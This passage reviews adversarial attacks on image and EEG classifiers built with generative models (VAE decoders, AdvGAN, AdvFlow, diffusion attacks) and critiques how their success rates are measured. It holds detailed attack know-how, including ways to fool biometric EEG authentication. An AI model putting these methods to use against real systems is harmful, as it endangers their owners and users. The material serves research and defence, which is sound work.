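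The evidence for this explanation is only correlational. Stronger blurring of the code should favour low frequencies even more, yet it reduced the average success rate from 97.8% to 82.3%. Blurring also makes the perturbation smaller, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of frequency from that of size. A test with perturbations of equal size but different frequencies would separate them.

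The search takes 38 seconds per photograph, compared with 23 for P2FA and half a second for GI-FGSM.

### Retraining the decoder

An attacker can avoid a search for each input by putting the attack into the decoder's weights. *Man-in-the-Middle Attacks against Machine Learning Classifiers via Malicious Generative Models* (2019) does this in two stages:

1. Train an encoder and decoder together as an ordinary VAE, so that the decoder learns to reproduce clean inputs.
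2. Freeze the encoder and continue training the decoder on a new loss, which combines a Carlini-Wagner margin with the size of the difference between x' and x.

After the second stage, the decoder turns the code of an ordinary image into an adversarial version of that image in one pass. The first stage gives the decoder a good starting point, and an attacker who wants a different target class only has to repeat the second.

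This design changes the decoder and keeps the code fixed, whereas a latent search does the opposite. It also weakens the claim that the outputs are realistic, because the second stage trains the decoder to fool the classifier, and only the distance term keeps its outputs close to the training data.

The preprint trained one decoder for each of the ten target classes and tested them on 1,000 images per dataset, all of which the classifier had labelled correctly before and after a harmless reconstruction. This selection prevents ordinary reconstruction errors from counting as successful attacks, but it leaves out the images that the VAE reproduces worst. The table gives the average rate at which the classifier chose the target class.

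| Classifier under attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| The one used in training | 97.6% | 99.6% |
| A different one, with a surrogate used in training | 38.2% | 58.6% |

The rates hardly changed when the codes came from a different encoder. With the original classifier, they were 97.9% on MNIST and 99.7% on CIFAR-10. With a different classifier, they varied widely between target classes, from 31.1% to 90% on CIFAR-10.

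The high success rates came with large changes to the images. These are the mean distortions, apparently measured in L2:

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained decoder | 3.9 | 4.8 |
| AdvGAN | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.9 | 0.16 |
| FGSM | 7.5 | 16.6 |

On CIFAR-10, the decoder's changes were about 30 times as large as those of the Carlini-Wagner attack. The images were also blurry, which the preprint attributes to the VAE's reconstruction quality. It proposes using generators that produce sharper images, such as a VAE trained with a GAN's discriminator.

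Another of its experiments points to the same cause. In the Carlini-Wagner attack, a wider lead for the wrong class (a larger κ) requires a larger perturbation. For the retrained decoder, raising κ from 1 to 40 did not increase the distortion. This is expected if reconstruction error accounts for most of the distance. An error of length 4.7 and an unrelated adversarial change of length 1 combine to √(4.7² + 1²), or about 4.8. Doubling the adversarial change would increase the total only to 5.1.

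## GANs, normalizing flows and diffusion models as generators

The retrained decoder's images are blurry because a VAE compresses each image into a short code. Other generative models avoid this compression, but a GAN has no encoder, a normalizing flow needs a code as large as the image, and a diffusion model needs many passes to produce one image.

### AdvGAN

An ordinary GAN turns a random code into an image. AdvGAN's generator G takes the clean image x instead and outputs a perturbation G(x). It draws nothing at random, so it has no latent code and no need for a KL term. Xiao and colleagues train it to minimise

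L_adv + α · L_GAN + β · L_hinge.

L_adv is the targeted margin loss. The other two terms, each averaged over the training images, are

L_GAN = log D(x) + log(1 − D(x + G(x))) and

L_hinge = max(‖G(x)‖₂ − c, 0).

The discriminator D outputs the probability that its input is a real image. Training D raises L_GAN, and training the generator lowers it. If D gives an altered image a probability of 0.1, the second logarithm is −0.11. If the generator improves until D gives 0.9, that logarithm falls to −2.3. In their experiments, Xiao and colleagues replaced the logarithms with squared errors, which made training more stable.

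The hinge penalises only the part of the perturbation's length beyond c. This is a soft limit, so the experiments also used a hard L∞ bound of 0.3 on MNIST and 8 levels on CIFAR-10. *NODE-AdvGAN* (2024), a later variant, also fixes the budget ε during evaluation so that its results are comparable with those of other attacks.

Xiao and colleagues say that the discriminator's real examples come from the original class of x, which would keep a truck looking like a truck. But the discriminator, as written in the paper, receives no label, so it can enforce the class only if the attacker trains a separate one for each class, as Ren and colleagues did for film reviews.

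They also removed terms from the loss on MNIST, keeping the bound of 0.3. The attack loss plus a plain L2 penalty gave a success rate of 86.2%. Replacing the plain penalty with the hinge raised it to 91.1%, which makes sense because the hinge doesn't penalize perturbations that are already short enough. Surprisingly, adding the discriminator raised it to 98.3%, even though its objective conflicts with the attack loss. Perhaps the discriminator favours changes that lose less of their effect when clipped to 0.3. The comparison doesn't measure realism, which the discriminator is meant to improve.

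#### Keeping the surrogate up to date

When the target's gradients are unavailable, AdvGAN trains its generator against a surrogate model. With a surrogate trained once on clean images, the attack succeeded on only 10.3% of CIFAR-10 images against one ResNet and 13.3% against another. Xiao and colleagues then alternated between training the generator against the current surrogate and retraining the surrogate on the target's outputs for the newest adversarial images. This raised the success rates to 78.5% and 81.8%.

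This is likely because a surrogate can match the target on ordinary photographs and still disagree with it on altered ones, which are the inputs the generator produces. The attacker has to query the target throughout training but not afterwards.

### Searching a GAN with and without a starting image

*Generating Natural Adversarial Examples* uses an ordinary GAN trained on clean data, with codes of 64 numbers for MNIST. To find a code for a given x, Zhao, Dua and Singh train a separate network, the inverter I, to minimise

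‖G(I(x)) − x‖ + λ · (distance between z and I(G(z))).

The first part measures reconstruction error on real images. The second draws z from the Gaussian prior, decodes it and measures how well the inverter recovers z. This has some of the effect of a KL term, although it doesn't directly constrain the codes of real images.

The random search tests up to 5,000 codes at each radius around I(x), widens the radius by 0.01 each round and keeps the successful code nearest to I(x). Against LeNet, a small convolutional network, the nearest successful codes were 1.61 away on average. Reaching that radius would take about 160 rounds, or up to 800,000 queries. A coarse-to-fine search was about four times faster.

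The objective penalizes distance between codes but does not limit the distance between x and x'. If the inverter reproduces x so badly that the classifier already mislabels the reconstruction, the search ends at a code distance of zero. A nearby code can also change the true label. When the goal was to turn a "church" into a "tower", some of the generated pictures showed a narrower building or a tower in place of a tree, and a classifier that labels such a picture "tower" may be right. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they assume small changes preserve the class.

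Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, drop the starting image altogether. Their generator g takes a random code z and a class y, so it can draw a new 3 on request. The attack starts from a random code z⁰ and minimises

−log f(t | g(z, y)) + λ₁ · average of max( |zᵢ − zᵢ⁰| − ε, 0 ) − λ₂ · log c(y | g(z, y)).

Here f(t | ·) is the target model's probability for the wrong class t. The second classifier, c, was trained with the GAN and should still recognise class y. Zhao and colleagues stay near a code to preserve the content of x. This method has no x to preserve, and instead stays near z⁰ so that the searches don't all end at the same picture, as they might without that term.

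This objective doesn't guarantee that the label is correct, since c can make the same mistakes as the target. *AT-GAN* (2019) adds that an image c classifies correctly may still look unrealistic to a person.

### What the human raters judged

Song and colleagues therefore paid people to label the results. Five workers assigned each image a class or "N/A", and the majority vote became its label. On ordinary MNIST digits, 99.6% of majority votes matched the known label, so the procedure is reliable for digits.

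They made 1,000 images per digit against each of two certified classifiers, which come with a proof limiting how often changes of up to 0.1 per pixel can fool them. Each classifier gave every image made against it a label other than the requested digit, so the success rate is the share of images that people labeled as the requested digit. This was 86.6% for one classifier and 88.8% for the other, but only 48.3% and 57.3% for the digit 1, so about half of the apparent successes for that digit were not valid 1s. Under such changes, the proofs limit the error rate to 35.0% and 5.8%, but they don't cover entirely new images, so the attack doesn't contradict them.

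Workers shown a generated digit and a real one still identified the generated one 76.8% of the time for the first classifier. They identified PGD images 92.9% of the time when PGD had a budget large enough to succeed about as often.

The adversarial images transferred modestly to other models. Song and colleagues took the images that fooled an adversarially trained network and kept those with valid labels. Three other networks classified 93% to 95% of these images correctly, and the two certified classifiers got 77% and 84% right. Adding trainable noise of up to 0.3 per pixel lowered accuracy on four of these five models, to between 63% and 85%.

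The raters in the other two studies answered different questions. Zhao and colleagues asked 13 people whether 20 digits looked handwritten, but not which digit each one showed. The raters judged that 88% of the examples made against a random forest and 71% of those made against LeNet looked handwritten.

Xiao and colleagues showed workers pairs of photographs for two seconds and asked which was more realistic. The workers picked the AdvGAN version in 49.4% of 500 choices, about what guessing would give. But no pixel had changed by more than 0.01, which is under three brightness levels if the scale runs from 0 to 1. A perturbation that small almost certainly leaves the correct label unchanged, and almost any perturbation of that size might have passed the test.

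The success rates in *Generating Adversarial Attacks in the Latent Space* (Shukla and Banerjee, 2023) have a different problem. The discriminator is also the classifier under attack, and it is trained to give generated images the wrong label. The reported 92.9% success rate for targeted attacks on MNIST therefore measures how well the generator and classifier jointly learned to produce wrong labels, and is little evidence of how the attack would perform against an independent classifier.

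### Normalizing flows and exact inversion

A normalizing flow is a decoder that can run backwards. It consists of layers that are each easy to undo. In Real NVP, a common design, a layer splits its input into two halves, z₁ and z₂, and computes

x₁ = z₁ · exp(s₁(z₂)) + t₁(z₂), then x₂ = z₂ · exp(s₂(x₁)) + t₂(x₁).

The functions s and t are ordinary neural networks and need not be invertible. Suppose z₁ = 0.5 and z₂ = 2. If the first pair of networks gives a scale of 2 and a shift of 0.1, then x₁ = 1.1. If the second pair gives a scale of 0.5 and a shift of 0.3, then x₂ = 1.3.

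To invert the mapping, one feeds x₁ = 1.1 to the second pair, gets the same 0.5 and 0.3, and solves z₂ = (1.3 − 0.3)/0.5 = 2. With z₂ known, the first pair gives z₁ = (1.1 − 0.1)/2 = 0.5.

Each layer of a normalizing flow is invertible and outputs as many numbers as it receives, so a CIFAR-10 image has a code of 3,072 numbers. Decoding the code of x returns x, apart from rounding, so a flow avoids the reconstruction error that limits attacks through a VAE.

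Exact inversion also gives an exact density. With d as the decoder,

log p(x) = log p(z) − log |det ∂d/∂z|,

where the determinant measures how much the decoder stretches volume around z. For the layer above it is the product of the scales, 2 × 0.5 = 1. Training maximises log p(x) on real data directly. A VAE needs its KL term because it maximises only a lower bound, whereas a flow's encoder is the inverse of its decoder and needs no separate training.

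### AdvFlow

Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie (2020), in *AdvFlow*, train a flow on clean images and use it to attack a classifier without gradients. The attacker needs the class probabilities the target returns. The attack starts by encoding x exactly, then repeats these steps:

1. Draw 20 codes from a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ = 0.1.
2. Decode each one and project the image to within 8/255 of x.
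3. Query the target and compute the margin loss for each image.
4. Move μ towards the codes with lower losses.

The last step uses the same estimator as REINFORCE:

μ ← μ − α · average of [ loss · (z − μ)/σ² ].

Dolatabadi and colleagues rescale the 20 losses to have mean 0 and variance 1 before averaging. Suppose the code is one-dimensional and there are two draws, μ + 0.1 with a rescaled loss of −1 and μ − 0.1 with a rescaled loss of 1. The average is then −10, and at their learning rate of 0.02, μ rises by 0.2, towards the code with the lower loss.

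AdvFlow uses randomness to search for one adversarial image. The flow needs no retraining for a new target, but the attack must run separately for each input, taking up to 500 rounds, or 10,000 queries. No term in the objective keeps μ near the origin. Only the projection guarantees that the result stays close to the original image, and a projected image is no longer exactly an output of the flow.

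NATTACK, an earlier method, moves a Gaussian in the same way but without a learned model of the data. The table compares the two methods on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. Each dataset has three defended classifiers, all trained on adversarial examples.

| Target | Success, AdvFlow | Success, NATTACK | Mean queries, AdvFlow | Mean queries, NATTACK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
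| CIFAR-10, undefended | 99.4% | 100% | 949 | 238 |
| CIFAR-10, defended | 40.2–41.2% | 36.9–39.0% | 422–437 | 875–973 |
| SVHN, undefended | 90.3% | 98.8% | 1,572 | 409 |
| SVHN, defended | 41.5–50.8% | 35.4–50.3% | 480–693 | 756–1,243 |

AdvFlow needed about four times as many queries as NATTACK on undefended classifiers and succeeded less often. On defended classifiers, it succeeded slightly more often and used roughly half the queries. SimBA, a simpler attack that tries steps along fixed directions, used fewer queries than AdvFlow on six of the eight classifiers but succeeded less often on all the defended ones.

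These averages include only images on which every attack succeeded. Against a defended CIFAR-10 classifier, AdvFlow fails on nearly 60% of images, and each failure can use all 10,000 queries. If those failures were included, AdvFlow's average would be about 6,000 queries.

The learned data distribution matters more for avoiding detection. Dolatabadi and colleagues trained three detectors of adversarial images and measured the chance that each ranks a random adversarial image as more suspicious than a random clean one, where 50% is guessing. On CIFAR-10, a detector based on the Mahalanobis distance scored 98.0% against NATTACK, 99.5% against AdvFlow with a random, untrained flow, and 66.9% against AdvFlow with the trained one. So training on clean images, rather than the flow's architecture, makes the attack harder to detect. On SVHN the advantage was smaller, and one of the three detectors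 detected AdvFlow slightly better than NATTACK.

In *Exploring Adversarial Examples via Invertible Neural Networks*, Bai, Bagchi and Inouye (2020) use invertible networks whose output can change by at most a fixed multiple of the change in their input. They propose a fast latent-space attack that could speed up adversarial training.

### Diffusion models

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. The noising process mixes an image x with Gaussian noise ε. After k steps, the result is

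xₖ = √aₖ · x + √(1 − aₖ) · ε,

where aₖ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0. With aₖ = 0.64, a pixel of 0.5 and a noise value of 1 give 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.0. A network sees the noisy image and predicts ε. If it predicts 0.9 instead of 1, its estimate of the clean pixel is (1.0 − 0.54)/0.8 = 0.575.

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time, often adding fresh noise along the way. The process that adds noise to training images has no trained parameters and always ends close to a standard Gaussian, so the training loss needs no adjustable KL penalty to keep latent codes near the prior.

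#### Guidance by the target model

*ScoreAdv* (2025) adds an attack to each denoising step. The diffusion model first proposes a slightly cleaner image x̄, and the attacker then shifts it along the target model's gradient:

x̄ + s · ∇ log f(t | x̄).

With strength s, the final images roughly follow the density p(x) · f(t | x)ˢ. GAALV's ideal encoder reweights the prior in the same way, using the factor exp(−ℓ/β). If ℓ is the targeted cross-entropy, s corresponds to 1/β.

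Dhariwal and Nichol introduced classifier guidance in 2021 to make a diffusion model draw a requested class. A real picture of class t scores highly on both factors of the formula, so strong guidance towards "ship" can produce an actual ship. To get an adversarial example, the attacker has to keep the true label fixed by other means, either by using a class-conditional model to generate a truck or by starting from a photograph of one.

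Diffusion attacks differ in much the same way as the two GAN searches. *A Unified Framework for Stealthy Adversarial Generation via Latent Optimization* (2025) describes AdvDiff, which adds the target's gradients while the model generates an image, and DiffAttack, which alters an image's latent code. It also describes Diff-PGD, which passes the image through a diffusion model during a gradient search to keep the result natural.

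#### The limits of inversion

To start from a photograph, the attacker needs a noisy code for it. They can add random noise partway and then denoise, but this loses detail. At aₖ = 0.98 the image barely changes, which leaves little room for alterations, while at aₖ = 0.1 most of the fine structure is lost and the model has to generate it anew.

The alternative is to run a deterministic version of the denoiser backwards. Going from step k − 1 to step k requires the noise the network would predict at step k, which depends on the image one is trying to find. The usual remedy is to use the prediction at step k − 1 instead. The two predictions are close when steps are small, but the errors accumulate, and using more steps to reduce them takes more time. An attack that changes the code also leaves the path along which the inversion was accurate. Models such as Stable Diffusion, which denoise a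 VAE's code, add the VAE's reconstruction error. *IDATA* (2026) builds its transfer attack on an invertible diffusion model.

#### Recent results

The speed of a diffusion attack depends mostly on how many times it runs the denoising network. In *TAIGen*, Roy, Jain and colleagues (2025) use 3 to 20 sampling steps, where such attacks typically need hundreds, and report that their attack is ten times faster than earlier diffusion attacks. They found that perturbing the image during one interval of the process works about as well as perturbing it at every step. Their method applies attention maps to the red channel and perturbations guided by GradCAM to the green and blue channels. GradCAM maps the regions of an image that most affect a classifier's answer. The PSNR stayed above 30 dB on every dataset, which corresponds to a typical change of at most 8 brightness levels.

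*Latent Transfer Attack* reports that DiffAttack's images transferred poorly. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the attack succeeded on 92.7% of images against ResNet-50 itself and on an average of 45.9% against the eight other classifiers. With ResNet-152 and VGG-16 as surrogates, the average success rates against the other classifiers were 56.1% and 61.8%, respectively.

*Generating Risky Samples with Conformity Constraints via Diffusion Models* (2025) compares three diffusion attacks, including RiskyDiff, which it introduces. Each attack generated images to fool ResNet-50, and the table gives the error rates of three other classifiers on the ImageNet images.

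| Attack | DenseNet-121 | EfficientNet-B2 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvDiffuser | 32.9% | 30.6% | 29.7% |
| AdvDiff | 8.1% | 7.4% | 6.1% |
| RiskyDiff | 42.6% | 40.2% | 39.0% |

RiskyDiff also produced the highest error rates on CIFAR-100 (61% to 63%), but only 6% to 13% on NICO++, a set of photographs of objects in varied settings. For comparison, DenseNet-121 misclassifies about a quarter of ordinary ImageNet validation photographs, so AdvDiff's 8.1% suggests that its images are unusually easy for other classifiers, or that the test used easier classes. Error rates also rise when a generator draws the wrong object, so without human labels they overstate the success of attacks that change the content.

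### The four families compared

The table gives the usual case for each family.

| Family | Encoder | Density of the data | Work per example | Control of distance | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | Trained with the decoder | Lower bound, if trained to model data | One pass, or a search over the code | Weighted penalty, sometimes a projection | Blurry reconstruction, or a code with no effect |
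| GAN | None, unless trained separately | None | One pass for AdvGAN, a search for attacks on the code | Hinge and hard bound on δ, or a nearby code | Little variety, or a changed label |
| Normalizing flow | Exact inverse of the decoder | Exact | Up to 500 rounds of 20 queries in AdvFlow | Projection onto a budget | Code as large as the input, and many queries |
| Diffusion model | Fixed noising, or approximate inversion | Lower bound | From 3 to hundreds of denoising steps | Amount of noise added, or a limit on the code | Slow sampling, inversion error, or drift towards the target class |

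## Comparing generators with other attacks

An attack's success rate depends on the test conditions as well as on the attack. A fair comparison between a generator and another attack fixes these conditions:

- **Distortion budget.** Any attack succeeds more often if it may change the input more, so both need the same limit.
- **Attempts.** If one attack may draw 100 random codes per input, the other should get 100 restarts.
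- **Queries.** Checking an attempt against the target takes a query. In the strictest transfer setting, which *Defense That Attacks* (2025) adopts, the attacker has full access to surrogates but sends the target no queries while making the examples.
- **Training cost.** This includes failed runs and tuning as well as the final run.
- **Inputs counted.** Inputs that the target already gets wrong should not count as successes.
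- **Defence.** Both attacks should face the same defended target, which should still work on ordinary inputs.

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, built a benchmark that standardizes several test settings. It uses 1,000 ImageNet-style images, a perturbation budget of 16/255, ten steps for each untargeted iterative attack, and ResNet-50 as the default surrogate. Several attacks failed to beat VMI-FGSM, an earlier method that steadies each step with gradients from nearby points. Wang and colleagues blame unfair comparisons in the original papers, some of which omitted strong baselines.

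Their benchmark does not equalise everything. Some attacks compute one gradient per step, while others average many. The success rate also includes the target's ordinary mistakes. If the target misclassifies a share e of clean images and still gets them wrong after the attack, the reported rate R and the success rate s on the remaining images are related by

R = e + (1 − e) · s, so s = (R − e)/(1 − e).

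With e = 20% and R = 60%, the attack fooled the target on only half of the images it had classified correctly.

### When a generator pays for itself

Let T be the generator's training time, and let t_search and t_gen be the times that a search and the generator take per input. The generator has saved time overall once the number of inputs exceeds

N = T / (t_search − t_gen).

Ren and colleagues' text generator trained for one to three hours, then took 0.014 seconds per text, compared with 0.05 for TextBugger. The 0.036 seconds saved per text make up for the training time after 100,000 to 300,000 texts.

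This assumes that both attacks succeed equally often. An attacker could also try the generator first and run the search only on its failures. If the generator succeeds on a share p of inputs, the average time saved is p · t_search − t_gen. With p = 0.87, roughly the rate on short film reviews, the saving falls to 0.0295 seconds and the break-even point rises to about 120,000 to 370,000 texts. If the owner retrains the target before then, the attacker may have to train a new generator and restart the count towards break-even.

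### Three attackers with the same reward

Tapal and Bagley compared a VAE, a bandit and a GAN as attackers on EEG identification, giving each the same reward and 1,000 iterations. The VAE and the bandit learn only from the system's decisions to accept or reject. The bandit keeps an average reward for each of eight simple signal changes and mostly chooses the best so far, with a bonus for those it has tried less often. The GAN's generator has the same architecture as the VAE but trains by backpropagation through a surrogate that imitates the system's verification score.

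#### REINFORCE and its variance

An accept-or-reject decision has no useful gradient. REINFORCE avoids the problem by differentiating the probability of each random choice instead of its reward. The expected reward is

J = ∫ q(z|x) · r(z) dz.

The gradient of q equals q times the gradient of log q, so

∇J = E[ r(z) · ∇ log q(z|x) ].

The attacker can estimate this average from sampled codes and their rewards. For the mean of a Gaussian code, ∇ log q is ε/σ, where ε is the standard Gaussian draw that produced z. This gives the same kind of update as AdvFlow's.

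The estimate is right on average but very noisy. Suppose every draw has a reward of 1 and σ = 0.1. The true gradient is zero, yet a single draw gives an estimate with a typical size of 10. Subtracting a baseline from the reward reduces this noise, and because ε averages zero, it doesn't change the average estimate. With a baseline of 1, every estimate is then exactly zero. Tapal and Bagley use a running average of recent rewards as the baseline.

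A baseline cannot remove the noise from having many dimensions. Suppose the reward minus its baseline is proportional to one of the d random numbers used to sample the code. The gradient for each of the others should be zero, but a single draw gives each a random value about as large as the true gradient. The typical total error is √(d + 1) times the length of the true gradient, or 5.7 times for the 32-dimensional code used here. Even after averaging 33 draws, the typical error is still as large as the true gradient.

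The encoder-based attacker also has far more values to learn than the bandit. For recordings made while people watched flashed images, the encoder's first layer has about 1.3 million weights (5,184 signal values times 256 units) and the attacker has 1,000 rewards to train them, while the bandit has to estimate only eight averages.

Another possible problem is that the formula contains the encoder's distribution but no decoder weights. If the code is the only random choice, as the description implies, the reward gives the decoder no gradient. But Tapal and Bagley say the reward updates both networks, which would also require a random draw in the decoder's output.

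#### Results

The table shows how often the system accepted a recording as another person's. This version of the system compares each recording with the average of that person's enrolled recordings. Tapal and Bagley set its threshold to reject about 10% of genuine recordings.

| Recordings | Unaltered | Bandit | VAE | GAN with surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flashed images, first dataset | 10.3% | 13.5% | 2.9% | 2.4% |
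| Flashed images, second dataset | 11.1% | 16.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| At rest, four sets | 81.2–89.6% | 76.0–85.7% | 79.8–88.9% | 80.2–88.3% |
| Imagined movement, first dataset | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 1.0% |
| Imagined movement, second dataset | 7.4% | 5.4% | 4.9% | 11.4% |

Against the system for people at rest, all three attackers made acceptance slightly less likely on all four sets than it was for unaltered recordings. Without the column for unaltered recordings, the attackers would seem to defeat the system. The bandit had no option to leave a recording unchanged, which on the second flashed-image dataset would have earned about 0.7 × 0.111 + 0.3 = 0.38, slightly more than the 0.36 its best option averaged.

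The GAN's 11.4% success rate is also a poor summary, because the GAN never succeeded against ten of the 20 people, while its rates against six others ranged from 14% to 62%.

The ranking depends on the classifier. On the flashed-image data, the GAN reached about 20% against the linear support vector machine, similar to the VAE and far above the bandit. When its threshold is set so that false acceptances and false rejections are equally common, this classifier accepts only 1.0–1.4% of other people's recordings, so the attacks probably account for nearly all of the generators' success. The spread between people suggests that this success was concentrated on a few of them. On the second dataset, the VAE's mean success rate was 19.2% with a standard deviation of 38.5 points, close to the maximum of about 39 for that mean. The VAE therefore seems to have succeeded almost every time against about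 three of the 15 people and almost never against the rest.

These successes required changes of 32–48% of the original signal's magnitude, compared with 5–6% for recordings made at rest. The reward penalised large changes but set no limit, so the three attackers were not held to the same maximum change. They also used different information, because the GAN's surrogate was trained on enrolment data and the bandit's eight options reflected its designers' knowledge of how the system processes a signal.

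A third classifier, Gaussian naive Bayes, resisted all three attackers almost completely on the flashed-image data. However, it also rejected 78.5% and 52.4% of genuine recordings in the two datasets, far above the intended 10%, and a classifier that rejects most genuine recordings will also reject most attacks.

#### Advice to defenders

Tapal and Bagley advise against authenticating people from EEG recorded at rest, because the system fails even without an attack. For systems that use flashed images, they recommend showing a new sequence at every login and checking that the brain's responses match its timing, so an old recording no longer works. They see no need to change imagined-movement systems yet, but they did not test an attacker with access to the system's internal calculations.

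They also suggest checking whether the correlations between a signal's channels are unusual for a genuine recording, but they did not build a detector to do this. The GAN's discriminator is not a good substitute because it did barely better than chance, as expected after training against a generator that was itself being trained to fool it. A detector trained separately might do better.

### Why a generator's examples may transfer

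Per-input attacks such as FGSM and PGD often overfit the surrogate, as *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (2025) notes. They exploit details that other models don't share. A generator uses the same weights for many images, so it is less able to exploit a quirk that matters for only one of them, but it can still learn quirks that affect the surrogate on every image. Baluja and Fischer's generators were trained on many images and transferred poorly, so sharing weights across images is not enough to make attacks transfer.

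#### Attacking the middle layers

Nakka and Salzmann (2021), in *Learning Transferable Adversarial Perturbations*, changed what the generator tries to disturb. If f_ℓ(x) is the list of features that layer ℓ of the surrogate computes, their generator maximises

‖ f_ℓ(x) − f_ℓ(x') ‖²,

with every pixel of x' within a fixed distance of x. The loss needs neither labels nor the surrogate's final answer.

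Their argument is based on what each layer detects. Early layers respond to edges and colours, and disrupting them takes large perturbations. The last layers respond to whole objects in ways that depend on the architecture and the training data. Middle layers respond to textures, and their filters are similar across networks, so a perturbation that disrupts them in one network is likely to disrupt them in another.

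They compared this feature loss with two earlier generator methods, GAP and CDA, which train on the surrogate's class predictions. With VGG-16 as the surrogate and a limit of 10 brightness levels, all three methods changed VGG-16's label on more than 99% of 5,000 ImageNet images. The feature loss's advantage was in transfer to the four other classifiers, where the average fooling rates were 55.5% for GAP, 58.5% for CDA and 71.6% for the feature loss. Averaged over five surrogates, the rates were 73.5%, 76.5% and 86.8%, respectively.

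The generator's training images don't have to resemble the target's. When Nakka and Salzmann trained it on 40,000 comics, its fooling rate on ImageNet averaged 90.8%, this time counting the surrogates, compared with 89.4% when it was trained on ImageNet. Training on chest X-rays, which are much less like ImageNet photographs, gave 62.0%.

The fooling rate levelled off at about 5,000 training images, so an attacker may not need all 1.2 million. However, Nakka and Salzmann chose the layer by trying about five blocks of each surrogate. Each trial requires training a separate generator, which makes the first T in the break-even formula about five times as large. The best layer did not depend on the target, so an attacker can reuse it in later attacks with the same surrogate.

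#### Playing against a changing classifier

In *Adversarial Example Games*, Bose and colleagues consider an attacker who can't query the target but knows what kind of model it is and has similar data. They train a generator g and a classifier f against each other:

max over g, min over f of E[ L(f(g(x, y, z)), y) ] + λ · E[ L(f(x), y) ].

The generator tries to raise the classifier's loss on altered inputs, while the classifier learns to label them correctly. A second term, weighted by λ, keeps the classifier accurate on clean data, so that it resembles a model someone might deploy. Bose and colleagues found that the most effective attacks required a positive λ.

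The generator may need its random input when the target could be one of several classifiers. Suppose the target is either classifier A or classifier B, and one perturbation fools only A while another fools only B. A generator that always uses the first perturbation never fools B, but one that picks between the two with equal probability fools whichever classifier it faces half the time.

Bose and colleagues prove that at equilibrium the generator does as well as possible against the hardest-to-fool classifier in a given class. Their proof assumes that the generator can represent any function within the distance limit and that the class of classifiers is convex, but the class of neural networks with a fixed architecture is not convex. Whether training reaches the equilibrium is an open question. Even the best possible attack may rarely succeed if the class contains a very robust classifier.

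The reported average improvements over earlier attacks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 are 29.9% on undefended models and 47.2% on robust ones. These are relative gains, so a 47.2% improvement would raise a success rate of 20% to 29.4%.

Alternating training of attacks and defences can also cycle. *Machine vs Machine* (2017) describes attacks that work well against the immediately preceding defence but not necessarily against older ones. Researchers should therefore test a generator against classifiers from several stages of training before relying on its final success rate.

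### Recent results on undefended and defended targets

The benchmark by Wang and colleagues includes CDA and the generator by Nakka and Salzmann. The table compares them with two other attacks that use generative models and with four per-input searches. I-FGSM is iterated FGSM, and MI-FGSM adds momentum, which carries part of each step into the next. MEF looks for perturbations that still work after small changes, and OPS averages gradients over many transformations and random perturbations. The first column of percentages gives the average over seven undefended classifiers, excluding ResNet-50.

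| Attack | Kind | Undefended | Adversarially trained | NRP | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | search | 19.6% | 39.7% | 42.3% | 8.7% |
| MI-FGSM | search | 34.3% | 40.6% | 58.5% | 13.3% |
| MEF | search | 86.7% | 47.6% | 81.6% | 44.3% |
| OPS | search | 96.5% | 60.9% | 92.5% | 88.9% |
| Nakka and Salzmann | generator | 87.5% | 41.1% | 69.8% | 26.0% |
| CDA | generator | 76.7% | 42.1% | 70.8% | 32.5% |
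| Kim and colleagues | generator with random code | 53.5% | 38.4% | 32.2% | 26.3% |
| DiffAttack | diffusion model | 45.2% | 45.7% | 59.2% | 34.3% |

Nakka and Salzmann's generator does about as well as MEF on undefended classifiers and needs only one forward pass per image. Its weakest result on these classifiers is 53.5%, on the vision transformer ViT, where OPS reaches 90.6%. The argument about shared filters was based on convolutional networks, so it may apply less well to transformers.

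However, the generators and the searches may have used different surrogates, which could partly explain the low results for some generators. Wang and colleagues name ResNet-50 as the surrogate for the searches, but not in their table of generators. Kim and colleagues' generator succeeded on 71.7% of images against ResNet-50 and 89.4% against VGG-16, which would be odd if it had trained against ResNet-50.

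#### Adversarially trained classifiers

The adversarially trained classifier would probably make most of the errors counted in the generators' rates of around 40% without any attack. I-FGSM, which fools ViT on only 7.5% of images, gets 39.7% on this classifier. If the classifier's error rate on clean images is 38.4%, the lowest figure for it in the table, the correction given earlier leaves Nakka and Salzmann's generator with about 4% and OPS with about 37%.

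Nakka and Salzmann ran their own tests with a budget of 16 brightness levels and subtracted each target's error rate on clean images. The table therefore shows how many percentage points their generator, trained against SqueezeNet, added to that rate.

| Defence | Error on clean images | Added by the generator |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble adversarial training | 24.6% | 33.7 |
| HGD, a trained denoiser | 19.5% | 43.9 |
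| Random resizing and padding | 21.0% | 32.7 |
| Feature denoising | 51.1% | 7.1 |
| Training on PGD examples | 53.7% | 3.3 |

Against the PGD-trained classifier, the feature loss did worse than GAP and CDA, which added 5.8 and 5.4 points. The feature loss may have done worse because this classifier's middle layers respond to different textures than an ordinary surrogate's do. Nakka and Salzmann consider the last two defences impractical because both make so many mistakes on clean images.

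#### Purified inputs

NRP and DiffPure try to remove the perturbation before the image reaches the classifier. NRP uses a trained network, while DiffPure adds noise and then removes it with a diffusion model. With DiffPure, the classifier's accuracy is 74.0% against Nakka and Salzmann's generator but 11.1% against OPS. Testing only with the generator would therefore overstate the defended classifier's robustness by about 63 points. Its accuracy under a stronger attack could be lower still, because OPS attacks a surrogate and does not use the gradients of DiffPure or the classifier.

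The same error can occur without a defence. GAALV left 8% of the CIFAR-10 training images correctly classified, though both per-input attacks fooled the classifier on all of them. *Machine vs Machine* points out that the attacks a network can generate are a subset of all possible attacks. With unlimited computation and the same limit on perturbation size, a search could find any perturbation that a generator produces.

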